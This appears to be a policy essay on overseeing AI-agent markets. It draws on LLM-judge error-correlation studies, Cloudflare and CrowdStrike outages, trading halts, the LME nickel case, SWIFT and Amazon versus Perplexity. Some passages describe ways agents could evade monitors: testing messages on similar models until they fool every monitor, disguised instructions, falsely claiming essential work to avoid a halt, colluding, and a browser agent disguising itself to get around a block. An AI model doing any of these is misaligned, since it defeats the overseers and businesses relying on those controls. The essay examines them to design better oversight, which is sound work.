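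Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 64% of questions and would pick the same wrong answer on a little over 1%, so they would agree about 65.3% of the time. If they actually agreed 80% of the time, their similarity would be (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 is the maximum. The full measure, CAPA, also accounts for the probability each model gave to each answer.

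Goel and colleagues used this measure to test nine models as judges of 39 others. Each of the 39 answered 8,707 questions twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text. The researchers calculated similarity from the multiple-choice answers. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the correct answers.

Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself. The correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84, partly because more accurate models also tend to resemble good judges. After the researchers accounted for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. In one case, a large Qwen model marked a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%.

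If the packaging market's monitor and a seller's agent ran on similar models, the monitor might be more likely to accept that seller's mistaken claims, because it could make the same mistakes itself.

The researchers also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers. More capable groups made more similar mistakes. The study shows correlations but not their cause, and it relies on multiple-choice questions, which are quite unlike the messages and trades a market monitor would examine.

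### Newer judges and the value of a second opinion

Studies from 2026 have found the same problem in newer models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked each model whether the second sentence in a pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer.

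He then calculated the correlation between the errors of each pair of models. It is 0 if one model's errors give no information about the other's and 1 if both are wrong on exactly the same items. The average was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics turns this into an effective number of independent judges:

effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation. For Kohli's panel, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. At the same correlation, even a panel of a hundred judges would not be worth more than 2.6 independent ones.

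All nine models agreed on 319 items and were wrong on about 9% of them, while nine independent judges would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Using only the best model from each family slightly lowered the effective number, to 1.9. Some of the items were ambiguous, so a few of the unanimous errors may have been reasonable readings that most people did not share. But Kohli found a similar effective number, 2.0, on a different task, in which the models chose the better of two responses.

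Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three much newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on 400 pairs of responses. Each model chose the better response 91–93% of the time. But the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Together, they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. The correlation is uncertain (95% interval 0.42 to 0.68) because there were only 400 pairs and few errors.

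At a correlation of 0.56, adding a second monitor would raise the effective number of independent monitors from 1 to only about 1.3. The market's operator would pay for two monitors, and people would probably trust the monitors' agreement more than they should.

Greater variety can help, but it can also mean adding weaker judges. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five smaller, openly available ones. This raised the effective number, which measures how much independent information a panel provides rather than how often its majority is right, from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three newest models alone. On a second set of 300 safety-related pairs, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

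Two other studies suggest that mixing model families and types of judge is only a partial remedy. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges from all four model families it tested favoured responses from their own family. This bias could also affect who stays in charge, since groups of agents from one family never replaced their first manager in the Hierarchical Game. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different type of automated judge and found that both made many of the same errors.

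*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* recommends giving supervisors different signals and separate ways to observe the network. In the packaging market, one monitor could read the agents' messages while another compared payments with delivery records from warehouses. If a disguised instruction fooled the first monitor, the second could still detect payments for boxes that had not arrived.

None of these studies tested monitors against an opponent. A seller that wanted to deceive the market's monitor could test messages on similar public models until one fooled them all. Correlations measured on ordinary test questions may therefore understate how often several monitors would miss the same attack.

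### The case for keeping a shared monitor

A shared monitor can also spread repairs quickly. By 13:37, Cloudflare's engineers were confident that the feature file was the trigger, and less than an hour later they had installed a working version across the network. Website owners did not have to repair anything. If each owner had run their own bot detector with the same fault, some would have taken days to fix it and others might never have noticed.

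The same applies to new attacks. If a disguised instruction fooled one purchasing agent in the packaging market, a shared monitor could start blocking it for every agent the same day. With separate monitors, each owner would have to hear about the attack, write a rule and test it.

A large overseer can also afford better staff. Few trade associations could hold an emergency exercise for 200 engineers or keep people on call through the night. Many small monitors might have more faults in total than one well-run large monitor, although each fault would affect fewer agents.

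But a central repair works quickly only if the failed machines can still receive it. Cloudflare controlled the machines that had failed. CrowdStrike's update left its customers' computers restarting repeatedly, and it took ten days, until 29 July, for about 99% of its Windows installations to come back online. An agent market would be closer to CrowdStrike's position if the monitor ran inside each owner's agent and a bad update stopped the agent from starting.

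Cloudflare's changes suggest that an operator can gain some of the benefits of separate monitors without dividing its authority. It can run independent copies for different groups of agents, release updates in stages and keep the last version that worked. These measures would limit accidents but do little against capture. A captured operator could use staged releases to introduce a biased rule, starting with the sellers least able to complain.

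## Trading halts: New York 2010, China 2016 and London 2022

Exchanges stop trading on purpose, whereas Cloudflare's network stopped traffic by accident. US stock markets have had rules for trading halts since shortly after the crash of 1987, and DeepMind's researchers borrow the idea for their graded circuit breakers with hidden triggers. A halt gives people time to check their information, correct mistakes and find money. But a halt on one exchange can send orders to another, and traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it starts. If the exchange also cancels earlier trades, it decides who keeps a profit.

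### New York, 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. Some shares sold for a cent during this "flash crash". The prices of more than 300 securities varied by more than 60%, according to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says*.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, both investigated. Their staffs released preliminary findings on 18 May and a full report on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

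The full report begins with a large investor that wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-Mini is a futures contract that follows an index of 500 large US companies. The investor's program aimed to sell at 9% of recent trading volume, whatever the price. Fast automated traders bought some of the contracts and resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

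At 2:45 p.m., an automatic safeguard called Stop Logic paused E-Mini trading on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) for five seconds. Buyers returned. According to slides that the SEC and CFTC (2010) presented that month, the rebound began at this pause.

The E-Mini traded only on the CME, but a typical share traded on about a dozen venues with different rules. When a share moved too far, the New York Stock Exchange slowed automatic trading in it to attract more buyers or sellers. Other exchanges kept trading and could ignore New York's slow quotes, so sell orders could go to venues with fewer buyers. Some exchanges also declared "self-help", which let them stop sending orders to an exchange that was responding too slowly. In their preliminary report, CFTC and SEC (2010) staff asked an advisory committee to consider these "disparate trading conventions and rules across various markets".

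The September report put more weight on a different set of pauses. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved abnormally, so that staff could check for errors. Each firm had good reason to do this, but so many stopped at once that some shares had almost no genuine buyers left. Sell orders were then matched with stub quotes, absurdly low bids such as one cent that firms posted only because they had to quote some price.

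The evidence that mismatched exchange rules drove the crash is therefore weaker than the evidence that firms withdrew together. Both are reasons for caution about dividing the power to halt trading. If each trade association in the packaging market could pause only its own members, purchasing agents that had lost one group of sellers would move to the next, spreading the cascade. Under distributed oversight, where each owner decides alone when to withdraw, the agents still trading might find only sellers asking a hundred times the usual price.

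The five-second pause helped stop the fall in the E-Mini, partly because nobody could trade that contract elsewhere, but many individual shares kept falling for several more minutes.

### Limit up-limit down and its trouble in August 2015

Within weeks, US exchanges adopted a common pause for large companies' shares. If a share moved 10% in five minutes, every exchange stopped trading it for five minutes. This prevented orders from moving to an exchange that was still open. But the pause came only after a trade at an extreme price, so a single mistaken order could halt trading in a share.

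A rule called limit up-limit down, which the SEC approved in 2012, replaced these pauses. It works as follows:

1. The system calculates a share's average price over the previous five minutes.
2. It sets a band around that average, 5% either way for most large companies during the middle of the day.
3. No exchange may carry out a trade outside the band.
4. If the price stays stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, every exchange pauses the share for five minutes.

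If the average is $40, for example, the share can trade only between $38 and $42, so an order to sell at any price cannot reach a one-cent stub quote. A share worth $35 can still fall to that price, because the band moves down with the average, but it takes longer.

The rule had its first severe test on Monday, 24 August 2015, after share prices fell around the world. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) reports that before US exchanges opened, the most heavily traded index fund was more than 5% below Friday's close and the E-Mini had fallen to its own 5% limit. That day, limit up-limit down stopped trading more than 1,000 times in 327 exchange-traded products. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* cites an estimate that exchange-traded funds accounted for about 85% of the day's halts.

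An exchange-traded fund owns a basket of shares, and its own shares trade on an exchange. Professional traders normally keep the fund's price close to the value of the basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. If some of the shares in the basket have stopped trading, the basket is hard to value or sell, so these traders offer less for the fund or withdraw. The fund's price then falls below the value of its holdings and reaches the edge of its price band, which halts trading in the fund too. SEC chair Mary Jo White said that some funds traded at sharp discounts that morning.

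The SEC partly blamed repeated halts on the reopening rules of NYSE Arca, which listed most of these funds. Arca limited how far a fund's reopening price could move, so some funds reopened at a price that left many sellers without buyers, fell again and were halted again. The National Law Review's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2016) notes that the SEC's analysis covered the lack of a uniform approach among exchanges. The exchanges had agreed on how to stop trading but used different procedures to restart it until they later adopted a common one.

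Halts contributed to the day's losses, but so did investors' many orders to sell at whatever price they could get. Concerned about links between markets, the SEC commissioned the *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017), an exploratory study of how the halts affected options and futures.

The packaging market has similar links. If the operator paused trading in cardboard, agents that sell finished boxes would not know what their next box would cost to make. They might raise their prices steeply or stop quoting, which could set off a second breaker. Separate breakers for each product, though meant to contain a halt, could therefore spread it to other products.

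### China, January 2016: a breaker that lasted four days

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. If the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, moved 5% in a day, all share trading would stop for 15 minutes. If it moved 7%, trading would end for the day.

On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index fell 5% in the early afternoon. The loss reached 7% a few minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January, the index fell 5% within 15 minutes of the opening, and the loss reached 7% a minute or two after the pause ended. That evening, the China Securities Regulatory Commission, the market's regulator, suspended the breaker.

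Deng Ge, the regulator's spokesman, said the breaker was not the main cause of the fall but had a "magnet effect". As the index approached the threshold, some investors traded early to avoid being locked in, which pushed the index towards the threshold faster.

A simple calculation shows why this can be rational. Suppose an investor can sell now or wait. If the market stays open, it will recover a little and waiting will gain G. If the breaker closes the market first, the investor will have to sell tomorrow at a lower price and will lose L. Selling now is better if

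pL > (1 − p)G, or p > G / (G + L),

where p is the probability that the breaker closes the market. If G is 1% and L is 3%, the investor should sell once p exceeds 25%. But each sale pushes the index down and raises p, which gives the next investor a reason to sell. Investors who would otherwise have waited can therefore cause the halt they fear.

China's two thresholds were close together, which made this worse. After the pause at 5%, a further fall of only two percentage points would close the market. In the United States, the thresholds are 7%, 13% and 20%, and only the last stops trading for the day. US markets reached the first threshold on four days in March 2020 but never reached the second.

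The timing in China fits the magnet effect but does not prove it. Investors had other reasons to sell, including a falling currency, weak manufacturing figures and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. A market falling fast enough to lose 5% may soon lose 7% whatever the rules are. Share prices also kept falling without the breaker, and the index lost about 6% on 26 January.

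Theory gives the idea better support. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of a market with a known threshold. In the model, the price becomes much more volatile as it approaches the threshold, and so more likely to cross it. The model's breaker affects prices even on days when it never stops trading, because investors take the possibility of a halt into account.

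Studies of share trading disagree. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Cho, Russell and colleagues, 2003) examined Taiwan, where a share's price could rise or fall by at most 7% a day. It found that prices accelerated as they approached the upper limit, but the evidence for the lower limit was weak. If panic selling were the main cause, one would expect the opposite. *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Abad and Pascual, 2007) found no such effect in Spain, where reaching a limit led only to a short auction. This may be because traders have little reason to rush if they know they can trade again in a few minutes.

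A known trigger could affect AI agents more than human investors. An agent could recalculate p after every trade and sell within a fraction of a second, and agents that run on similar models might all sell at once. Hiding the threshold, as DeepMind's researchers propose, might make cautious agents leave even earlier, because any fall could close the market. The Spanish result suggests shorter pauses as a remedy, which would not require the operator to keep secrets from the firms it oversees.

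### London, March 2022: a short squeeze in nickel

The circuit breakers in New York and China followed fixed rules, but in London a chief executive decided when to stop trading and what to do about trades already made.

A trader with a short position in nickel has promised to deliver the metal later at a fixed price, and loses money if the market price rises. As the losses grow, the trader has to pay more into a deposit, called margin. The trader can end the exposure by buying nickel contracts, but if many short traders buy at once, they push the price up and increase one another's losses. This is called a short squeeze.

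On the London Metal Exchange (LME), a sister company called LME Clear stands between every buyer and seller. It collects margin from the exchange's members and takes over a member's positions if that member cannot pay. In his Court of Appeal judgment in *Elliott Associates LP v The London Metal Exchange*, Lord Justice Males (2024) calls LME Clear the effective guarantor of every contract on the exchange.

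After Russia invaded Ukraine, the price of nickel for delivery in three months rose from just under $30,000 a tonne to $48,078 on 7 March. Matthew Chamberlain, the LME's chief executive, thought the market was still orderly because the war might disrupt supplies. The price then doubled overnight. The times and prices below come from Males and the *Final Notice* (2025) of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British regulator.

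| London time, 8 March | Price per tonne | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 01:00 | about $50,000 | Electronic trading opens |
| 04:49 | $60,000 | Staff in Hong Kong switch off the automatic price limits |
| 05:44 | $70,000 | |
| 06:08 | $101,365 | The price peaks |
| 06:33 | $80,010 | |
| 08:15 | above $80,000 | The LME suspends nickel trading |
| 12:05 | | The LME cancels all nickel trades since midnight |

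Chamberlain woke at about 05:30, saw the price and could find no news to explain it. By about 05:50 he had concluded that the market was disorderly. Investigators later traced the spike to several large short positions. One belonged to Tsingshan, a Chinese company that uses nickel and had built up its position in private contracts outside the exchange. The LME could not see such contracts at the time. A packaging operator would have the same difficulty if agents moved their deals to outside channels.

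### Four options and who would bear the loss

At 07:24, LME Clear's staff calculated that members would have to pay another $19.75 billion in margin by 09:00. They expected at least five members to default, and Chamberlain thought four others were at risk. LME Clear would then have had to buy nickel to close the defaulters' short positions, which would have raised the price and caused more defaults. Its chief executive, Adrian Farnham, later called this a "death spiral".

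Suspending trading did not undo the trades already made that morning. At 09:00, Chamberlain, Farnham and at least 23 other executives discussed what to do with them.

| Option | Extra margin | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the trades and use their prices to set margin | $19.75 billion | Several members would probably default |
| Keep the trades but set margin from the previous day's close | $0.57 billion | LME Clear would hold too little if buyers at the higher prices defaulted |
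| Keep the trades but change their prices | Not calculated | Traders would be bound by prices they had never agreed |
| Cancel the trades | None for the cancelled trades | Sellers would lose their profits |

Chamberlain cancelled the trades. Nobody at the meeting could say when the market had become disorderly, so he went back to the last point when he was confident it was orderly, the previous day's close. The cancellation therefore covered trades from just after 01:00, when the price was only about 4% above that close, as well as those made at $100,000.

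Mr Justice Swift and Mr Justice Bright (2023), in *Elliott Associates L.P. v The London Metal Exchange*, put the value of the cancelled trades at about $12 billion, while the FCA's figure is $13.4 billion. Sellers lost much less than that, because they kept their nickel or their option to buy it. Cancelling a sale agreed at $80,000 a tonne cost the seller $31,922 a tonne compared with the previous close and saved the buyer the same amount. Elliott, an investment firm that had bought options months earlier because it expected the price to rise, put its lost profits at $456 million, and Jane Street, a trading firm, put its own at $15 million. No court has tested either figure, because damages would have been assessed only if the firms had won.

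The gains went to the buyers, to anyone with a short position and to members that might otherwise have defaulted. LME Clear also benefited, because it did not have to cover those members' losses. The exchange kept nickel trading closed until 16 March, by which time Tsingshan's banks had agreed to support the company.

### What Elliott alleged and what the courts decided

Elliott and Jane Street asked the High Court to declare the cancellation unlawful. Jane Street argued publicly that traders should be able to rely on trades made in good faith, as Tobin and Desai (2023) report in *London Metal Exchange Triumphs in Lawsuit Over Canceled Nickel Trades*.

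The conflict-of-interest argument was that the LME had used a power meant for the whole market to protect its members or itself, at the expense of people who had made lawful trades. Some of the supporting facts were undisputed. The LME and LME Clear are commercial companies with the same ultimate owner, Hong Kong Exchanges and Clearing, and their boards owe duties to shareholders as well as to the public. Members worried about margin had contacted Chamberlain and his colleagues that morning, and at least one had urged them to cancel the trades. Nobody consulted Elliott, which was not a member.

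The LME had an interest in the outcome, and some of the firms that stood to gain could reach the people making the decision. These facts do not show that the interest or the access influenced the decision. Elliott did not allege bad faith, and the courts rejected the claim of improper purpose.

The LME's defence was that its rules allowed it to cancel trades, that the situation was exceptional and that it had acted for the market as a whole. The High Court accepted this in November 2023. Elliott appealed, Jane Street did not, and the Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal in October 2024. Males held that:

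- the exchange had the power to cancel and did not need a published policy saying when it would use it
- an open meeting to hear from traders was impractical in the time available
- the 08:15 notice had warned that the LME might reverse trades, and affected traders had some opportunity to object in the next four hours
- it was rational to reject the option of keeping the trades with margin set from the previous day's close, after which cancellation was "almost inevitable".

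Judges in such cases ask whether a decision was lawful, which is a lower standard than whether it was the best available. Males went further on one point and said that Farnham appeared to have been right to reject the cheaper margin option. But the notice invited questions only from members, so Elliott would have had to find another way to object.

Males also disagreed with parts of the High Court's ruling, which had given the LME wide discretion over whom to consult, partly because Elliott had agreed to its rules. He held that a court must decide for itself what fairness requires, and that signing a contract does not weaken the ordinary protections of public law. On property rights, Linklaters' *Where public law and commercial contracts collide* reports that the appeal judges accepted Elliott's trades as possessions but found that the power to cancel had been part of them from the start.

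Even a successful challenge might not have won damages, because under British law an exchange owes them for its actions as a regulator only if it acted in bad faith or breached human rights.

### The price limits that staff switched off

In March 2025, the FCA fined the LME £9,245,900, reduced from £13.2 million because the exchange settled early. This was the FCA's first enforcement action against a British exchange. The fine was for weak controls before and during the spike, and the FCA's notice contains no criticism of the decision to cancel trades.

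The LME's electronic platform had two automatic limits, one on the price gap between consecutive trades and one on how far the price could move over a longer period. The second had never stopped a trade in any metal until 7 March 2022. Staff treated both as protection against typing errors and faulty programs, and let deliberate trades through on request. Limits applied this way are of little use against a squeeze, in which every trade is deliberate. AI agents could easily get past them by confirming that they had intended their orders.

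A team in Hong Kong, usually two people, watched the market overnight. Nobody had told them that senior managers were worried about members defaulting. They widened the limits as the price rose, but alerts kept arriving and traders telephoned to complain about rejected orders. At 04:49 they switched off both limits. They emailed colleagues who were not at work about the price rises and the change, but did not telephone anyone because they regarded switching off the limits as routine.

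By then, the wider limit allowed the price to move by at most $6,000 an hour, or about $7,900 in 79 minutes. With the limits disabled, the price rose $41,365 in that time. Staff might have widened the limit again, so the comparison doesn't show what the price would otherwise have been. But the FCA concluded that disabling the limits let the price rise much faster. The LME accepted this in a statement carried by Markets Media's *First FCA Enforcement and Fine Against a Recognised Investment Exchange*, but also pointed to the large positions outside the exchange.

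The managers who cancelled the trades did not learn until about 9 March that their staff had disabled the limits. They did not tell the FCA until 19 May, although it had asked about the limits on 6 April. The FCA does not accuse them of deliberately misleading it. Males thought that knowing the limits had been disabled would not have changed Chamberlain's decision, because the market was disorderly whatever the cause.

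That is probably right, but the exchange's failure helped create the emergency, and the exchange then used its strongest power in a way that put the cost on sellers. It paid a fine of about $11.9 million, by the conversion in *UK watchdog fines London Metal Exchange over handling of 2022 nickel crisis*, which is less than 3% of what Elliott alone says it lost.

The LME also told almost no one outside the exchange about the wider limit and never announced it to the market. Outside reviewers who examined its controls in 2020 and 2021 concluded that it lacked an adequate way to restrain prices. The LME said they reached that conclusion because they had not known about the wider limit. The rules the LME broke require an exchange to publish how it manages volatility but let it keep the specific settings private. An agent market could likewise publish its rules and keep the triggers secret.

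### Choosing winners before an emergency

A discretionary halt benefits some traders at the expense of others, even if the overseer is honest. Suppose the price of sterile film triples in an hour and the packaging operator has to decide whether to cancel that hour's trades. It will probably hear from its largest customers first. If it cancels the trades, hospitals that overpaid get their money back, and manufacturers lose sales that they made within the rules. If it lets the trades stand, the hospitals bear the losses.

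The operator could reduce this problem by deciding more in advance. After the flash crash, US exchanges cancelled trades at prices more than 60% away from those just before it. They chose that threshold after the market had closed, and somebody who had sold at 59% below the earlier price got nothing back. The SEC and CFTC's September report warned that uncertainty about which trades would be cancelled could make firms less willing to trade in a crisis. US exchanges have since adopted fixed thresholds.

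Fixed thresholds also have a drawback, because traders can aim for them. Males also doubted that anyone could define every exceptional case beforehand, and thought it might be undesirable to try. A market could use a fixed threshold for single mistaken trades and keep a wider power for emergencies. A separate body could then decide whether the firms that gained should compensate those that lost. That body would have time to hear both sides, which the LME said it did not have on the morning of 8 March.

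The packaging operator has the same mixture of roles as the LME. Freshfields' *Regulating regulators* describes British exchanges as bodies that regulate trading while the FCA regulates them. Courts and an outside regulator could examine the LME's decision, although they took between 20 months and three years. An agent market would need similar outside scrutiny, but most of its members could not wait that long.

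### Where the comparison with agents fails

A trading halt leaves most things outside the exchange as they were. Nickel stays in its warehouse, and a factory that has metal can go on using it. But AI agents order supplies, schedule deliveries and answer customers, so halting them can stop the service they provide. A purchasing agent might be halted after paying for sterile film but before telling the warehouse where to send it. A government order to shut down AI systems could interrupt many such services at once.

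The operator would therefore need ways to stop agents safely, which exchanges rarely have to consider. It could let each agent finish its current task, block only new commitments, or transfer urgent orders to people. But a dangerous agent could exploit any exception by claiming to be in the middle of something essential.

Cancelling agents' transactions would also be harder. The LME could cancel trades because they were contracts for nickel due in three months, and nobody had delivered any yet. An agent's purchase might lead within minutes to a shipped box, a second purchase or a message someone has already read. The operator could return the money but not undo these effects.

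Exchanges also have the advantage that price is a single number everyone can measure, although Chamberlain still had to judge whether a rise was disorderly. The operator of an agent network would have no single number for detecting that agents were colluding or had collectively become capable of something dangerous. An agent breaker would probably rely on less certain signals and raise more false alarms. The Hong Kong team responded to a night of alerts by turning off the safeguard.

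It is also unclear what agents would do during a pause. People can use the time to telephone a supplier or ask a manager for money. The five-second pause in Chicago shows that a stop can also help when many of the traders are programs, but those programs could not discuss the halt with one another. Agents that can communicate might use the time to correct a mistake or agree on what to do when the market reopens. The operator would have to decide whether to keep their communication channels open, which no stock or metal exchange has had to do for its traders.

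## Control through access points: SWIFT, and Amazon against Perplexity

A body that controls a connection other people need can use its power against one participant at a time. This can be less noticeable than an exchange halting trading, which every trader knows about at once.

Suppose a box manufacturer earns $10,000 a month through the packaging market and could earn $7,000 by selling elsewhere. It will put up with fees, delays and demands for information that cost it less than $3,000 a month in total, because it would lose more by leaving. If most buyers elsewhere then move to the market, the manufacturer could earn only $1,000 outside it, and the market's operator could impose costs of up to $9,000 a month. The operator gains this power because the manufacturer's alternatives have become worse.

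The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman distinguish two effects of controlling an access point. The panopticon effect is the ability to observe what passes through, and the chokepoint effect is the ability to deny passage. A government can use either effect without owning the access point, as long as it has legal authority over the company that owns it.

### US access to SWIFT's records after 2001

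SWIFT is a bank-owned cooperative in Belgium that carries messages between more than 11,000 financial institutions. It does not hold or move money. When a Brazilian importer pays a Turkish supplier, SWIFT carries the instruction from one bank to the next, and the banks adjust the accounts they hold with one another. The messages typically name the payer, the recipient and the amount.

Soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury began its Terrorist Finance Tracking Program. SWIFT kept a copy of its messages at a data centre in the United States, so the Treasury could demand records of payments between people in other countries. The Treasury used administrative subpoenas, which an agency can issue without a judge's approval. Their legal basis was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 and an executive order of 23 September 2001.

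SWIFT negotiated some limits. The Treasury could search the records only for terrorism investigations, and SWIFT's representatives could watch the searches and stop them. US officials credited the programme with helping to catch Hambali, an organiser of the 2002 Bali bombings. But the banks' customers knew nothing about the programme until American newspapers revealed it in June 2006.

In 2010, SWIFT stopped using the United States to store messages between European banks. An agreement between the EU and the United States, in force since 1 August 2010, still lets the US Treasury request European data. Europol, the EU's police agency, must first check that each request is necessary and as narrow as possible. In 2011, Europol's data protection supervisors found that it had approved requests too vague to check properly. Europol also receives leads from the Treasury's programme, so it benefits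 from the access it is supposed to limit. If the packaging market lets an outside body approve requests for its trading records, it should choose one that does not want to use them.

### The exclusion of Iranian and Russian banks

Governments have also used SWIFT to deny passage.

| Date | What happened | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| 17 March 2012 | SWIFT disconnected about 30 Iranian banks | EU Council Decision 2012/152/CFSP, followed by Regulation 267/2012 |
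| Early 2016 | Most of these banks regained access | The EU lifted sanctions under the 2015 nuclear agreement |
| November 2018 | SWIFT suspended some Iranian banks again | No EU law required it; a US law of 2012 allowed sanctions on messaging providers |
| 12 March 2022 | SWIFT disconnected seven Russian banks | EU Regulation 2022/345 |
| 14 June 2022 | SWIFT disconnected three more, including Sberbank, Russia's largest | EU Regulation 2022/879 |

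In 2012 and 2022, EU laws named the banks that SWIFT had to disconnect. In 2018, the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement and restored its own sanctions, but the EU still supported the agreement and told European companies not to comply with those sanctions. SWIFT suspended Iranian banks anyway, saying it was protecting the stability of the financial system. Another government can therefore pressure a company to exclude participants that the company's own government wants to keep.

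The EU also made exceptions for its own needs. It at first left out Gazprombank, through which European customers paid for Russian gas.

Exclusion from SWIFT made payments slower and more expensive but did not stop them all, because a bank can send instructions in other ways. Russia's central bank had begun building its own messaging system in 2014, after threats of exclusion. In June 2024, the EU prohibited its banks outside Russia from connecting to that system. The harm from losing SWIFT is hard to isolate because other sanctions froze many of the same banks' assets.

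### A proposal to control AI agents through payments

In September 2025, *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents* proposed using both of Farrell and Newman's effects on AI agents. Denton, who works in payments operations at the Bank of England, published it on Bank Underground, a blog where the Bank's staff give their personal views.

Many proposals for controlling AI focus on the advanced chips needed to train large models. Chips are practical to control because officials can detect and count them and only a few companies supply them. Denton argues that payments have the same advantages and also offer control over what a model does after release. An agent with money can hire people, advertise, or buy computing power to copy itself. Most of its payments would pass through a few banks and card networks, which the law already requires to identify customers and block illegal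 transfers.

He suggests five kinds of control:

- compulsory registration of wallets that agents control
- tighter management of the software connections through which agents reach financial services
- limits on the purpose, number or value of an agent's payments
- flags for unusual payments, with a way to refer them to someone for review
- powers, prepared in advance, to refuse service to agents in high-risk situations.

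People would keep their freedom over their own money, while agents would operate in a separate tier. A spending limit could prevent a small mistake from becoming a large one. Denton's example is an agent that spent $31 on a dozen eggs for a journalist without asking him to confirm.

The controls depend on one another. If each wallet had a limit of $200 a day, an owner with a thousand wallets could still spend $200,000 a day. The limit would therefore need a registry linking every wallet to its owner, and that registry would face the same breach risks as other identity authorities.

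Denton calls access to payments a "de facto 'kill switch'" and says that agents cannot act at a meaningful scale without that access. This is probably too strong, because an agent can send a million messages or break into a computer without buying anything. It could also use digital currency, although Denton points out that it would usually need a regulated exchange to convert this into ordinary money. The proposal is more convincing as a way to slow agents that need to buy things, and Denton acknowledges that enforcement need not be perfect.

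### What happened at SWIFT and the limits of a payment ban

A ban on an agent's payments could be narrower than the exclusions from SWIFT. Disconnecting a bank affects all its customers, including those who have done nothing wrong, whereas a card network could refuse payments from one agent's wallet without affecting its owner's other accounts.

But it would be harder to decide how much notice to give before a ban. The EU published its rule on the first seven Russian banks ten days before it took effect, which gave other banks time to finish or redirect payments. The same notice would give an agent that was stealing money ten more days to steal. A ban without notice could interrupt an honest agent's order halfway, as a trading halt could, so a person would have to approve payments for orders already placed.

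Denton calls the approach reversible, because an authority could give agents access to payments and withdraw it later, or relax the rules if fears proved exaggerated. Iran's experience suggests that reversal can be incomplete. After 2016, its banks could use SWIFT again, but many large European banks still refused to deal with them for fear of US penalties. A payment company might likewise keep refusing an agent after the authority had cleared it, because one customer's fees would not justify the risk.

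The proposal leaves open who would hold these powers, but suggests a central bank, consumer regulators, industry bodies or a new authority. Whoever held them would also see what the agents bought. US access to SWIFT's records began as an emergency measure and has lasted for more than two decades. A law that created a register of agents' wallets should therefore specify from the start who may search it and for what purpose.

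### Amazon's complaint about an unannounced agent

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet. Comet's Assistant can log into a user's Amazon account, search for products and place orders. Amazon controls access to its store and wants to decide which agents may use it.

The dispute began in November 2024 over an earlier Perplexity service, Buy with Pro, which ordered goods through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Amazon alleges that Perplexity agreed to keep its agents out of the store until the companies reached terms, then broke that agreement (PPC Land, *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*). Amazon detected Comet in August 2025 and blocked it. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) alleges that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block.

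The letter centres on identification. Websites usually learn which browser a visitor uses from a label called a user-agent string. Amazon says Comet presented itself as Google's Chrome browser, so the store could not easily distinguish the agent from a person. If a faulty agent ordered the wrong product from thousands of accounts, a store that recognised the agent could stop it without blocking customers who shop for themselves.

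Kaba also cites security reports on ways to trick Comet, including hidden instructions on a web page and a link that could steal data. He argues that Perplexity's terms let it collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for their security. The letter doesn't identify an Amazon customer who lost data this way, but a store can reasonably act on a known weakness before a theft occurs. IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* (2026) reports a separate lawsuit over Comet's privacy settings, filed in November 2026. No court has yet tested its allegations.

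Amazon argues that the agent needs the store's permission as well as the customer's. It makes the same argument about other companies' agents. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, quotes an Amazon spokesperson who compared shopping agents to food delivery apps and said those apps should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

### Perplexity's reply and Amazon's own agents

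Perplexity accused Amazon of using legal threats to block innovation (Insurance Journal, 2025). It says customers should be free to choose the AI that shops for them, and that Amazon has a commercial reason to object. The company said in a statement that AI agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" on Amazon (The Indian Express, *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*). On appeal, it argued that the ban aimed to stifle AI rivals (Law360, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, 2026).

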